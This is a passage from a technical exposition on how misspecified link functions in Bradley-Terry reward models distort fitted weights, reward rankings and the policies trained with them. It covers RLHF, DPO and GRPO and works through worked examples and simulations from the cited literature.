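Repeated judgements can distinguish error from disagreement, which the total number of wins does not. If the same person compares A with B several times and keeps changing their mind, the noise is mostly error. If each person is consistent but people differ from one another, the noise is mostly disagreement, and a developer could give A only to the users who prefer it.

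## Rewards computed from features

The fits described so far gave every item its own free score. A reward model instead computes scores from features that many answers share, so it can score an answer that nobody has judged. Because the features are shared, an error on one pair can also change the scores of other answers, even those to different prompts.

A linear reward is the easiest case to analyse. Describe each answer by a list of numbers, such as its accuracy and the warmth of its tone, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them. For two answers to the same prompt, write x_1, x_2 and so on for the amounts by which the first answer exceeds the second on each feature. The reward difference is then

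b·x = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + …,

where b is the list of fitted weights. Suppose that utility is a weighted sum of the same features, with true weights β. Judges then choose the first answer with probability G(β·x). Econometricians call β·x, which here is the utility difference, the index.

With unlimited data, the logistic fit has one score equation for each feature k:

E[x_k (G(β·x) − σ(b·x))] = 0,

where E is the average over all comparisons. The fitted model therefore gets the average amount of each feature in the chosen answers right. It need not get any single answer's wins right, as a fit with free scores does.

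Suppose there is one feature with a true weight of 1, and judges follow the probit link Φ(t). The two answers differ by 1 unit of the feature on half the prompts and by 3 units on the other half. If each answer had its own free score, the prompts would not affect each other, and the fitted score differences would be 1.67 and 6.61. Fitting a single weight to both groups gives 1.76 and score differences of 1.76 and 5.27, so each group changes the other's scores.

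When the reward is computed from one feature, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to choices that follow a different link function changes only the reward's scale. With two or more features, the ratios between their weights also matter, because they determine, for example, how much extra warmth makes up for a loss of accuracy.

### Recovering the weights up to one constant

Under one condition on the features, a wrong link leaves those ratios intact. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave such a result for models of discrete choice. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended it to a wide class of regressions in which the true link is completely arbitrary. For a logistic fit to pairwise choices, it says that the limiting weights equal cβ for a single constant c if

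- the loss is convex in the fitted score difference, as the logistic loss is;
- the average loss has a minimum at finite weights;
- for every list of weights b, the average of b·x among comparisons with the same index is proportional to the index.

The third requirement, the linearity condition, is the restrictive one. It holds if the feature differences are normal with mean zero, whatever their correlations. It also holds for other elliptical distributions centred on zero, whose contours of equal density are ellipses.

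Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, set out the proof in a few lines. Let y be 1 if the judge chooses the first answer and 0 otherwise, and write the loss as

L(b·x, y) = log(1 + exp(b·x)) − y(b·x).

Take any candidate weights b, and look only at comparisons with the same index s = β·x and the same choice y. Within this group b·x still varies, because different combinations of features can give the same index. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so

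E[L(b·x, y) | s, y] ≥ L(E[b·x | s, y], y).

The choice depends on the features only through the index. Once s is known, y therefore carries no further information about x, and E[b·x | s, y] = E[b·x | s]. By the linearity condition, this equals cs for some constant c. Averaging over all the groups gives

E[L(b·x, y)] ≥ E[L(cβ·x, y)].

So for any weights b, some multiple cβ of the true weights does at least as well. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, cβ does strictly better unless b·x and cβ·x are always equal. The best weights must therefore be a multiple of β. Intuitively, any part of the score difference that the index does not explain does not help predict the choice, and a convex loss penalises this extra variation.

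The constant c must also be positive, because a negative one would reverse every preference. At c = 0, the derivative of the average loss with respect to c is −E[s(G(s) − 1/2)]. For a symmetric, increasing link, s and G(s) − 1/2 have the same sign, so this derivative is negative. Because the loss is convex in c, its minimum lies at a positive value.

The argument does not require the features to vary by similar amounts. Suppose both true weights are 1, and the differences in accuracy and tone are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. Accuracy then accounts for most of the variation in utility, but it contributes on average the same 97% of the utility difference in lopsided comparisons as in close ones. Any stretching of large utility differences therefore affects both weights in the same proportion.

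### Simulations with normal features

Jeon and Kim apply the theorem to search results, where a document's relevance is a weighted sum of features such as its length and number of keywords. Their version requires the feature differences to be normal with mean zero. They consider this reasonable when the number of documents is huge, but adding documents does not change the shape of the distribution the features come from.

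To test the result, they simulated rankings of four documents with three independent normal features, true weights of 1, 0.5 and −1, and normal noise. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs. With 100 rankings, the average ratios of fitted to true weight were 0.566, 0.608 and 0.557. With 10,000, they were 0.576, 0.576 and 0.575. The theorem predicts this agreement between the three ratios, but their common value is puzzling, because the set-up described should give a ratio of about 1.2.

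The theorem does not require the logistic loss. Jeon and Kim repeated the simulation with two other convex losses, from the ranking methods RankSVM and RankBoost. With 10,000 rankings, the three ratios were all 0.744 for RankSVM and between 1.131 and 1.134 for RankBoost.

*Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) tests how the type of noise affects the size of the weights. In the simulations, a person chooses an option if x_1 + x_2 plus a noise term is positive, so both true weights are 1. The features are independent and normal, and the noise has the same variance in every case. The table gives averages over 100 simulated samples. The average effect is the change in choice probability per unit of x_1, averaged over the sample.

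| Noise | Fitted weight | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.005 | 0.128 |
| Normal | 0.956 | 0.126 |
| t with 6 degrees of freedom | 1.028 | 0.130 |
| Two equally likely values | 0.835 | 0.121 |

Two-point noise is an extreme case, since its link is a step function that jumps from 0 to one half and then to 1. Even so, the average effect hardly changes, and Cramer concludes that the substantive results of logit analysis are quite robust.

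Normal features explain most of this robustness. By a result known as Stein's lemma, if the features are normal with mean zero, the average of x_k times any function of the index equals the covariance of x_k with the index, multiplied by the function's average slope. Applying this to both parts of the score equation gives, for every feature,

β_k × (average slope of G) = b_k × (average slope of σ),

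where the slopes are taken at the true and fitted utility differences. The left side is the true average effect of the feature and the right side is the fitted one, so with unlimited data the two are equal under any link. The small differences in the last column are mostly real differences between the simulated populations. Under two-point noise, for example, the true average effect is itself 0.121.

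Cramer's design also could not have revealed a distorted ratio between the fitted weights. The two features have the same distribution and the same true weight, so by symmetry their fitted weights must converge to the same value as the sample grows, whatever the link function.

In his other simulations, he left x_2 out of the fit, so its contribution became part of the noise. The weight on x_1 fell from 1.00 to 0.66, while its average effect stayed at 0.129. A reward model that omits an independent influence on people's choices will therefore tend to have smaller weights on its other features. This, too, would be only an error of scale if the remaining features were normally distributed.

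### Two features in the wrong ratio

The linearity condition can fail in a very ordinary way, because different prompts test different qualities. Suppose that answers to arithmetic prompts differ only in accuracy, always by 3 units, and that answers to letter-writing prompts differ only in tone, always by 0.5. Both true weights are 1 and the judges follow the probit link. No comparison involves both features, so the fit sets each weight separately:

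accuracy: h(3)/3 = 6.61/3 = 2.20

tone: h(0.5)/0.5 = 0.81/0.5 = 1.61.

Suppose that on a new prompt, one answer has an extra 1.2 units of tone and the other has an extra 1 unit of accuracy. The answer with the better tone has the higher utility, and judges would choose it 58% of the time. But the model adds 1.94 points for the tone and 2.20 for the accuracy, so it ranks that answer lower and predicts that judges would choose it only 43% of the time. The same reversal occurs for any advantage in tone between 1 and 1.36 units.

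Under the Cauchy link used earlier, the weights are 0.72 for accuracy and 1.22 for tone. The model overvalues tone and scores an answer with an extra 1.5 units of accuracy below one with an extra unit of tone.

The linearity condition fails because accuracy makes up the whole index when the index is 3 and none of it when the index is 0.5. Large utility differences always come from accuracy, so the link's effect on large differences changes accuracy's fitted weight. If the features were normally distributed, even with very unequal spreads, each feature's average share of the index would be the same at every value of the index.

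A developer could easily miss this error, because the model exactly predicts every choice probability on arithmetic and letter-writing prompts. Testing it on new comparisons of the same kinds would not reveal the error, which appears only when one answer is more accurate and the other has a better tone.

Adding comparisons that involve such a trade-off fixes the problem. As with the four-item probit chain, a few direct comparisons have a large effect. The fit ranks the two answers correctly if the data include one such comparison for every 26 of each of the other kinds. If all three kinds are equally common, the weights become 1.85 for accuracy and 1.78 for tone.

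### How large the error can be

Cramer quotes Ruud as admitting that his result rests on an assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Ruud did not claim that the link can be ignored in general.

Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, worked out how much a partial failure of the condition matters. Their bound concerns a line fitted by least squares, so it is not a guarantee for a logistic fit. It limits the angle between the fitted and true weights, where an angle of zero means that all the ratios are right:

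sin²(angle) ≤ ν²(1 − R²) / [(1 − ν²)R²],

or 1 if that is smaller. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the least-squares fit explains. The other quantity, ν², measures how badly the linearity condition fails. For any weighted sum of features, plot its average against the index and measure how much of the sum's variance comes from the curve's departure from a straight line. The largest such share over all weighted sums is ν². It is zero when the condition holds, and the bound then forces the angle to be zero.

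Duan and Li illustrate it with two features spread uniformly over a square. The condition holds if the two true weights are equal or if one of them is zero. It fails most when one weight is a third of the other, where ν² is 2/27. If the link can have any shape, the angle can reach 58 degrees when R² is 10%. If the link can only rise, as links for choices do, the angle never exceeds 12.5 degrees. That is still substantial, since it could raise the smaller weight from a third to about 0.6 of the larger one. The link that produces this error is flat for small utility differences and steep for large ones.

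They also compare the bias with ordinary sampling error. In the two-feature example, the worst-case bias is about as large as the sampling error with only a dozen observations, and with more observations the bias may be larger. For a given ν², the sample size at which the two are equal grows in proportion to the number of features minus one, so with 1,001 features it would be about 12,500 observations. Preference datasets for reward models are often larger than that, so collecting more comparisons may not reduce the main source of error.

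A logistic fit resembles least squares when all its predicted probabilities are close to one half, because σ is nearly linear there. On lopsided pairs, the two methods can err in opposite directions. In the accuracy-and-tone example, least squares would give tone 2.3 times the weight of accuracy, while the logistic fit gives it 0.73 times.

Skewed features can also cause failure. Park and Weisberg fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic link. When two independent features had exponential distributions and true weights of 1 and −1, the fitted weights were off by an average angle of 26 degrees. With weights of 1 and 1, the condition held by symmetry and the error was small. Pairwise comparison would remove this failure, because the difference between two independent draws of a skewed feature is symmetric, and the condition holds for weights of 1 and −1 when the differences are symmetric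 and identically distributed. The condition would generally still fail for weights such as 1 and 0.5, unless the differences were normal.

### Getting the signs right

A developer may only want to know whether people like or dislike a feature. Guggisberg proves that a logistic fit recovers the sign of each weight under conditions he describes as easily satisfied, even if the choice model is wrong in other ways.

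In one of his simulations, 1,000 people each choose between two alternatives, and some people's choices are noisier than others'. The true weights are −2 and 1. When the noise varies by a moderate amount between people, the limiting weights are −1.13 and 0.74. Both signs are right, but the ratio of their sizes falls from 2 to about 1.5. When he instead adds a random preference for particular alternatives, with a standard deviation of 2, the weights are −1.17 and 0.67.

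Guggisberg notes that this lets a researcher use the wrong model to test whether a true weight is zero. In simulations with a true weight of zero and the same uneven noise, a test designed to give false alarms 20% of the time did so.

Correct signs are enough to rank two answers correctly when one is at least as good on every feature, but not when each is better on a different feature. In the accuracy-and-tone example, both signs are correct and the model still ranks the wrong answer first.

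The signs can also be wrong for some arrangements of the features. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate a theorem from their earlier work. It concerns cases that a weighted sum of two features can classify perfectly before each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half. However small that probability is, there is a set of three kinds of case for which minimising the logistic loss, or any similar convex loss, gives weights that misclassify half the cases.

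Their construction translates directly into comparisons of answers. Suppose that judges answer at random 20% of the time and otherwise almost always choose the better answer, so that the better answer wins 90% of the time. Let the true weights be 1 and −0.1. The judges see these comparisons:

| Feature differences | Share of comparisons | Utility difference | True chance for the better answer | Fitted chance |
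|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 0 | 25% | 50 | 90% | 92% |
| 1 and −1 | 50% | 1.1 | 90% | 47% |
| 1 and 5 | 25% | 0.5 | 90% | 73% |

The fitted weights are 0.049 and 0.185. The second has the wrong sign, and the model gives the worse answer the higher reward in half of the comparisons.

The first row causes the error. Because some answers are random, the option with a utility advantage of 50 is chosen only 90% of the time, and the fit can match that rate only if the first feature's weight is close to 0.05. A weight that small can't account for the other comparisons, so they appear to depend on the second feature. Raising the second feature's weight improves the prediction in the third row more than it worsens the prediction in the second row. This failure is visible in the data because one prediction is off by 43 percentage points.

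Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that researchers have wrongly blamed the convex loss for this result. They show that the same kinds of loss give the best possible predictions on the same data if the model is more flexible than a weighted sum, such as a decision tree. That is encouraging for neural networks, but a reward model is more constrained than the classifiers they study because it has to score each answer separately and subtract one score from the other. The four-item reversals described earlier happened even though each item's score could take any value, so flexibility in the features does not remove every error that a wrong link can cause.

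### Manski's maximum score

Charles Manski proposed a method in 1975 that requires neither a known link nor normally distributed features. It assumes only that the answer with the higher utility wins more than half the time, whatever the features of the two answers. This means the noise must have a median of zero for every combination of features, so econometricians call the assumption a median condition.

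Chen, Gao and Wen (2025), in *ReLU-Based and DNN-Based Generalized Maximum Score Estimators*, explain how this identifies the weights. Let H(x) be the probability of choosing the first answer, minus one half. The median condition makes H(x) positive when the index β·x is positive and negative when the index is negative. Manski's estimator chooses the weights w that maximise

E[(y − 1/2) × 1{w·x > 0}],

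where 1{w·x > 0} equals 1 if the weights favour the first answer and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the choices turns y − 1/2 into H(x). The largest possible total comes from including every comparison in which H(x) is positive and leaving out every one in which it is negative, and the true weights do exactly that. In data where each pair counts in both orders, the method amounts to finding the weights whose ranking agrees with as many of the judges' choices as possible.

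Because only the majority direction matters, the shape of the link is irrelevant, and the link can even vary from pair to pair. In the earlier example with unequal noise spreads, a balanced logistic fit ranked B above A, although A was better and won more than half its comparisons with each of the others. Maximum score applied to free item scores would rank A first, given enough data. In the example with random answers, it would favour the better answer in every row of the table.

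The method recovers only the direction of the weights, because doubling them all leaves every ranking unchanged. It does not measure how far apart two answers are in units of noise.

Maximum score also needs comparisons that show how the features trade off. Manski's proof that the data determine the ratios of the weights requires a feature that varies continuously over a wide range. In the original accuracy-and-tone data, every pair of positive weights agrees equally well with the choices, so maximum score could not determine how tone trades off against accuracy. The logistic fit did produce a ratio, but it came from the assumed link. Adding the trade-off comparison would show only that 1.2 units of tone are worth more than 1 unit of accuracy.

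Many features of text are discrete, such as whether an answer contains a list or a refusal. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, show that with discrete features, maximum score can do worse than leave a range of weights open. Even with unlimited data, the set of best-scoring weights can be wider than the range consistent with the model. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches a random choice from a finite collection of sets rather than a single set.

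The original estimator's error also shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logistic fit. The criterion is a count that jumps as the weights change, so the gradient methods that train neural networks cannot optimize it directly. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (2026) avoids the difficult search by reformulating the problem as two linear programs, and allows for weights that the data determine only partly.

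Chen and colleagues replace the jumps with ReLU functions, which are zero up to a point and then rise in a straight line. Their method first estimates H(x) flexibly and then looks for weights that match its sign. If the choice probabilities are smooth enough, the error shrinks faster than the cube-root rate, but more slowly than for a logistic fit. They also build the second step into a neural network as a special layer. But their theory assumes that the noise distribution has at least as many continuous derivatives as there are features, which is a strong assumption when there are thousands of features.

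### From linear weights to neural networks

A neural reward model is also linear in its last layer, which multiplies a few thousand internal features by weights and adds them up. If the developer trains only this layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed, the linear results apply, provided that utility is a weighted sum of those features and the feature differences satisfy the linearity condition.

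Having thousands of features might help with the second requirement. Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, notes that this requirement can hold exactly for every list of true weights only if the standardised features are spherically symmetric. But he proves that, for a much larger class of distributions, it holds approximately for most lists of weights when there are many features. A wrong link would then usually change the ratios only slightly.

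This result is hard to rely on for a particular reward model. "Most" refers to weights that point in a random direction, and human preferences are not a random direction in a network's feature space. Steinberger and Leeb (2014) state in *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* that their methods cannot settle the matter for one fixed set of weights and one fixed distribution. They also give explicit upper bounds on the probability that the condition fails by more than a chosen amount, but with 4,096 features the bound is greater than 1 and so carries no information. It would fall below 1 only with nearly 200 million features. They note that stronger assumptions about the tails of the distribution would improve the bound dramatically, so the true error in a real network might be far smaller. The theorem also assumes that the features have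 a probability density, which rules out features that are often exactly zero.

Developers usually train the whole network, not only the last layer. The proof by Jensen's inequality then no longer applies, because it compares each candidate with a multiple of the true weights on fixed features, and training now changes the features too. Training can fit some of the link's distortion by changing the features. For example, a network could learn a curved function of accuracy that approximates the log-odds curve.

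If the network were flexible enough to give every answer its own score, the results on free scores would apply instead. The network would correctly rank answers drawn independently from one language model within each prompt, provided that all judges follow one symmetric link. The better answer does score higher on every arithmetic and letter-writing prompt. The reversal occurs on a new kind of prompt, where the scores depend on how the network combines what it learned separately about accuracy and tone. If it roughly adds the two, as the linear model does, it will make the same mistake. More flexibility does not prevent this, because no comparison in the training data shows how people weigh accuracy against tone.

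## What the distorted rewards do to the trained policy

Picking the best answer needs only the right order of rewards, but training a language model usually also needs the right ratios between reward differences. Training changes the model's policy, which is its probability of giving each possible answer to each prompt, and raising the probability of one answer leaves less for the others.

The earlier example with three answers illustrates both uses. C, B and A have utilities 0, 0.5 and 3. With balanced comparisons, their limiting scores are 0, 0.81 and 6.06 if judges follow the probit link, and 0, 0.54 and 2.37 if they follow the Cauchy link.

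### Picking the best of several answers

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with C 50% of the time, B 49% and A 1%. In best-of-n sampling, the developer generates n answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. With n = 50, the user sees A if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. Otherwise the user almost certainly sees B. These probabilities depend only on the order of the rewards, so the true utilities and both sets of limiting scores give the same result.

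In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make order-consistency the main requirement for a reward model, meaning that it must rank answers as the true utilities do. They argue that this is enough for methods based on sampling, because any increasing transformation of the utilities selects the same answer. In their view, fitting a Bradley–Terry model is potentially harder than necessary, since the model must also predict the choice probabilities.

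As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer alone, whether that answer won its comparison, and they use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. If the comparisons are balanced and the classifier can fit each answer's prediction separately, this ranks the answers to a prompt by their average wins, as a balanced logistic fit does.

Sun and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on a particular link. It assumes only that judges are more likely to choose correctly when the utility difference is larger, which is true of both the logistic and probit links. Under this assumption, a reward model that matches nearly all of the judges' choices must also rank most pairs correctly.

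However, the guarantee is weak for noisy data. Even with the most favourable constants, the formula guarantees the right order for 90% of pairs only if the model matches at least 99.94% of the choices. No model could do this on a large dataset if judges made random errors in even 1% of comparisons. The order-recovery theorem for balanced comparisons holds with much more noise, but it requires unlimited data and the same link function for all pairs.

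### A sure answer or a gamble

Unlike best-of-n sampling, which chooses between existing answers, training changes how likely the model is to produce each answer in order to raise the average reward. That average depends on the sizes of the differences between rewards, so an increasing transformation of the rewards can change which of two policies has the higher average.

Suppose a model can always give the safe answer B to a hard question, or it can attempt a more ambitious answer, which turns out as A with probability p and as C otherwise. The attempt's average utility is 3p, which equals B's utility of 0.5 when p = 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167. The two options have the same average reward at p = 0.134 with the probit scores and at p = 0.226 with the Cauchy scores.

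Between the true and fitted thresholds, the reward favours the wrong option:

| Chance of A | Scores used | Gamble's average utility | Utility of B | Gamble's average score | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Probit | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 20% | Cauchy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

If the gamble has a 15% chance of producing the excellent answer, the safe answer is better, but training on the probit scores favours the gamble. Training on the Cauchy scores favours the safe answer when that chance is 20% and the gamble is better. In this example, light tails make the policy take too many risks and heavy tails make it too cautious.

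The loss from choosing the wrong option is limited because the two options have similar utilities near the true threshold. It is at most about 0.10 per answer under the probit link and 0.18 under the Cauchy link.

The direction of the error also depends on which pairs the judges compare. If they never compared B with C, the threshold would be 0.232 under the probit link, making the trained policy too cautious, and 0.087 under the Cauchy link, making it take too many gambles.

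### Training with a limit on drift

In RLHF, developers usually keep the new policy π close to the starting policy π_ref by maximising the average reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π_ref. This divergence, which we used earlier to compare true and fitted choice probabilities, here compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to answers.

Moving a small amount of probability from B to A raises the average reward in proportion to r_A − r_B. It changes the penalty in proportion to

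β[log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))].

At the best policy these two effects are equal for every pair of answers, which gives

log[π(A)/π(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B)/β.

The policy is therefore proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to explain how direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a separate reward model. DPO solves the equation for r_A − r_B and substitutes the result into the logistic loss, so the policy's own probabilities replace the rewards.

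If the policy can assign any probability to any answer, DPO with unlimited data reaches the same policy as training on the limiting scores with the same β. The errors of the logistic fit therefore affect DPO too, even though it never computes a reward explicitly.

The formula also shows that scale error is harmless if the developer adjusts β to match. If every reward is c times too large, multiplying β by c leaves r/β, and so the policy, unchanged. The starting policy in the best-of-n example gives A a probability of 1%. With β fixed at 0.6, training on the true utilities raises that probability to 48%, while training on the probit scores raises it to 99% and training on the Cauchy scores raises it to only 23%.

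Now suppose the developer chooses β separately for each set of rewards to keep the divergence from the starting policy at 1.55, its value for the true utilities with β = 0.6. This requires a β of about 1.24 for the probit scores and 0.45 for the Cauchy scores.

| Policy | C | B | A | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.275 |
| Trained on true utilities | 16.1% | 36.2% | 47.7% | 1.612 |
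| Trained on probit scores | 18.0% | 34.0% | 48.0% | 1.611 |
| Trained on Cauchy scores | 12.7% | 40.5% | 46.9% | 1.608 |

Adjusting β removes most of the error, but the shape error remains. The Cauchy scores still give B too much probability, and the probit scores give it too little.

The remaining loss, however, is less than 0.3% of the average utility. Training on the true utilities gives the best policy for this divergence, and a small change in the policy near a maximum lowers the average utility very little.

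The error can still change which answer is most common. Yang and colleagues point out that the trained policy may continue to favour a worse answer if the starting policy favours it strongly enough. Whether the better answer overtakes it depends on the size of the reward difference, not only its sign. In this example, for any divergence between about 1.24 and 1.38, A is the most common answer after training on the true utilities, but B is the most common after training on the Cauchy scores.

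Errors in the order of the rewards are more serious. In the previous section's accuracy-and-tone example, the reward model ranked the worse of two answers higher. Letting the policy drift further would make the worse answer more common, whatever the scale of the rewards.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so a change that improves answers to some prompts can worsen answers to others. The developer then needs to know whether the gains outweigh the losses, which can't be determined from a ranking of the answers to each prompt.

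Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two language models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, which is worth 100. The other gives slightly better answers to the second and third prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

No algorithm that sees only which answer is better can always find the best available model. Two developers could agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. They would produce identical data, so the algorithm would have to choose the same model for both, even if the developers preferred different models.

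The theorem concerns choices that reveal only the order of the options. If judges are inconsistent and the developer knows the link, the choice percentages also reveal the utility differences relative to the noise. Inferring these differences, which the order doesn't provide, depends on the assumed link, so an error in the link matters for these trade-offs.

Suppose each of many prompts has two answers and the judges compare each pair directly. The answers differ by 3 units of utility on one prompt and by 0.5 on the others, so the large improvement is worth six small ones. Under a logistic fit with free scores, it would be worth 8.2 small ones if the judges' choices follow a probit link and 3.6 if they follow a Cauchy link.

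A change to the model that improves seven of the small prompts and worsens the large one raises total utility by 0.5 but lowers the total probit reward by about 1. A change that improves only four small prompts and worsens the large one by the same amount lowers total utility by 1 but raises the total Cauchy reward by about 0.3. These errors occur even though the fit ranks the answers to every prompt correctly.

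Whitfill and Slocum also prove that a distorted reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward if and only if it equals the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus a number that may differ from prompt to prompt. The added number cancels when policies are compared, because every policy must answer every prompt. The multiplier must be the same for all prompts, because otherwise the prompts' relative importance would change.

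One DPO run provides evidence that such trade-offs occur in practice. Of 100 validation examples tracked during the run, 27 ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell.

Even with the correct link, a reward model may not measure how important an improvement is. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over an otherwise identical answer with one, and accurate health advice over dangerous advice. If the choice percentages are similar, the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements a similar value. Another common link would not solve this, because the same percentage would still imply the same difference. Choices measure how reliably people pick the better answer, which may differ from how much the improvement matters to them.

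To solve this, they asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 judgements and compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses the amounts.

In the most direct test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so people could judge the models as a whole. Over 401 cases, the version with payments selected the model people preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. After full training on real data, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by its payment raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%, but this weighting favours the method trained on payments. DPO did better on questions of style.

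### Reward differences and the speed of training

The sizes of the differences in reward also affect how quickly the model learns. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in RLHF, adjust the model's weights in the direction that raises the average reward. If the model's current answers all have similar rewards, they give little indication of that direction.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this separation by the variance of the rewards over the policy's answers to a prompt. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. For simplified policies with a free parameter for each answer, they show that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one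 that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

This may help explain why developers cannot judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy alone. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly often correlates poorly with how well the language model trained with it performs. The paper proposes measures that count harmful ranking errors more heavily than harmless ones. These usually correlate better with the trained model's performance, but the correlation can still be weak.

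The shape error from a wrong link has a modest effect on training speed in the three-answer example. Suppose the model currently gives B and C equally often and almost never gives A, and the developer rescales the rewards so that C gets 0 and A gets 1. With the probit scores, the reward variance is then 65% of its correct value, which would raise the lower bound on training time by about 16%. With the Cauchy scores, the variance is 184% of its correct value, which would reduce the bound by about 18%.

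Some training methods, such as GRPO, standardise the rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. This corrects the scale of the rewards but not their relative spacing. In a group with one each of C, B and A, the middle answer gets −0.51 with the true utilities, −0.55 with the probit scores and −0.43 with the Cauchy scores.

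Standardising each prompt separately also discards information about which prompts matter more. If a group contains two different answers in equal numbers, their standardised rewards are always −1 and 1, whether their utilities differ by 0.5 or by 3.

*GOPO* (2026) goes further and trains on the ranks of the answers, because the sign of a reward difference may be reliable while its size is often biased. Using ranks removes the effect of any link that preserves the order, but it can introduce a larger error. Evenly spaced ranks would put B halfway between C and A, so the safe answer, B, would appear as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C. The true chance of A that makes the gamble as good as B is 16.7%, and both wrong links give values much closer to it.

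### From reward error to policy error

Kallus gives a general bound on how far errors in the reward can change the policy. Kallus first removes the harmless errors by choosing the multiplier a > 0 and the shift b(x) for each prompt x that bring a·r̂(x, y) − b(x), where r̂ is the fitted reward, as close as possible to the true reward of each answer y. The root-mean-square error that remains, ρ, is averaged over prompts and over the starting policy's answers.

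If the three answers are equally likely under the starting policy, ρ is about 0.04 units of utility for the probit scores and 0.08 for the Cauchy scores. For comparison, the standard deviation of the three utilities is 1.31. More comparisons of the same kind would not bring ρ to zero, because these scores are already the limit that the fitted scores approach as the number of comparisons grows.

Theorem 2 in the paper states that if the developer fixes the average divergence from the starting policy, then

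average policy error ≤ Cρ,

where the policy error is the absolute difference between the trained and the optimal probability of an answer. A small shape error therefore causes only a small error in the policy, as in the table above.

The constant C limits how useful the bound is for language models. The theorem guarantees only that some finite C exists, and it assumes that the starting policy gives each answer either zero probability or at least some fixed minimum. A 200-token answer has a probability of about 10^−60 if each token has a probability of one half. With a minimum that small, C could be very large. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that the limit on divergence restricts that policy.

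Kallus then tested the effect of a wrong link in two experiments with simulated preferences. The first involved no text. A small neural network had to choose one of 10 actions in situations described by 20 random numbers. Each run used 1,000 comparisons between pairs of actions, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The simulated judges followed the link

G(t) = ½σ(4(t − s)) + ½σ(4(t + s)).

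When the shift s is zero, the link is the logistic one that DPO assumes, up to the choice of unit. A larger s makes the link less logistic. DPO performed well at s = 0, but with the divergence held at 0.2, the average reward of its policies fell as s rose to 1.5.

The same family of links arises when judges have a constant position bias and see the answers in random order. The position term here is 4s, which equals 6 at the largest shift. When two answers are equally good, judges with that bias would choose the one in the favoured position 99.8% of the time. The strongest measured bias reported earlier was 2.35.

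The largest shift also makes the link almost flat near zero. An action that is better by 0.5 wins only 50.9% of the time, compared with 88% at s = 0. Choices between similar actions therefore contain very little information, which would make learning harder even for a developer who knew the link. Some methods do not assume a particular link, including *Sign-SZPO* and three that Kallus proposes. One of Kallus's three performed about equally well at every shift, so the loss of information alone does not explain DPO's decline.

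The resulting shape error is much larger than under an ordinary probit link. At s = 1.5, the log-odds for a utility difference of 2 are 78 times those for a difference of 0.5, although the true ratio of the differences is 4. Under the probit link Φ(t), that factor is 4.7 instead of 78. The experiment therefore shows that an extreme departure from the logistic link harms DPO, but it provides little evidence about how much harm a probit link would do.

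The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Kallus had it generate two answers to each of 5,000 prompts and used an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. The simulated judges followed the same kind of link, without the factor of 4 because the reward differences had a standard deviation of 1. DPO again did about as well as the other methods when the link was logistic, but did worse as the shift grew.

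This result is less certain, as Kallus acknowledges. The experiment had only four replications, each training run used about 400 of the comparisons by default, and the evaluation covered 64 prompts from the same set. Simulated judges were necessary to vary the link while keeping the true rewards fixed, but they don't show how far real judges' link departs from the logistic curve.

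## Whether choice data can reveal the true link

With unlimited comparisons of the right kind, people's choices fully determine their link function, so nobody would have to assume a logistic curve. Ordinary datasets may compare the wrong pairs or be far too small to distinguish one link from another.

### Measuring the link with unlimited data

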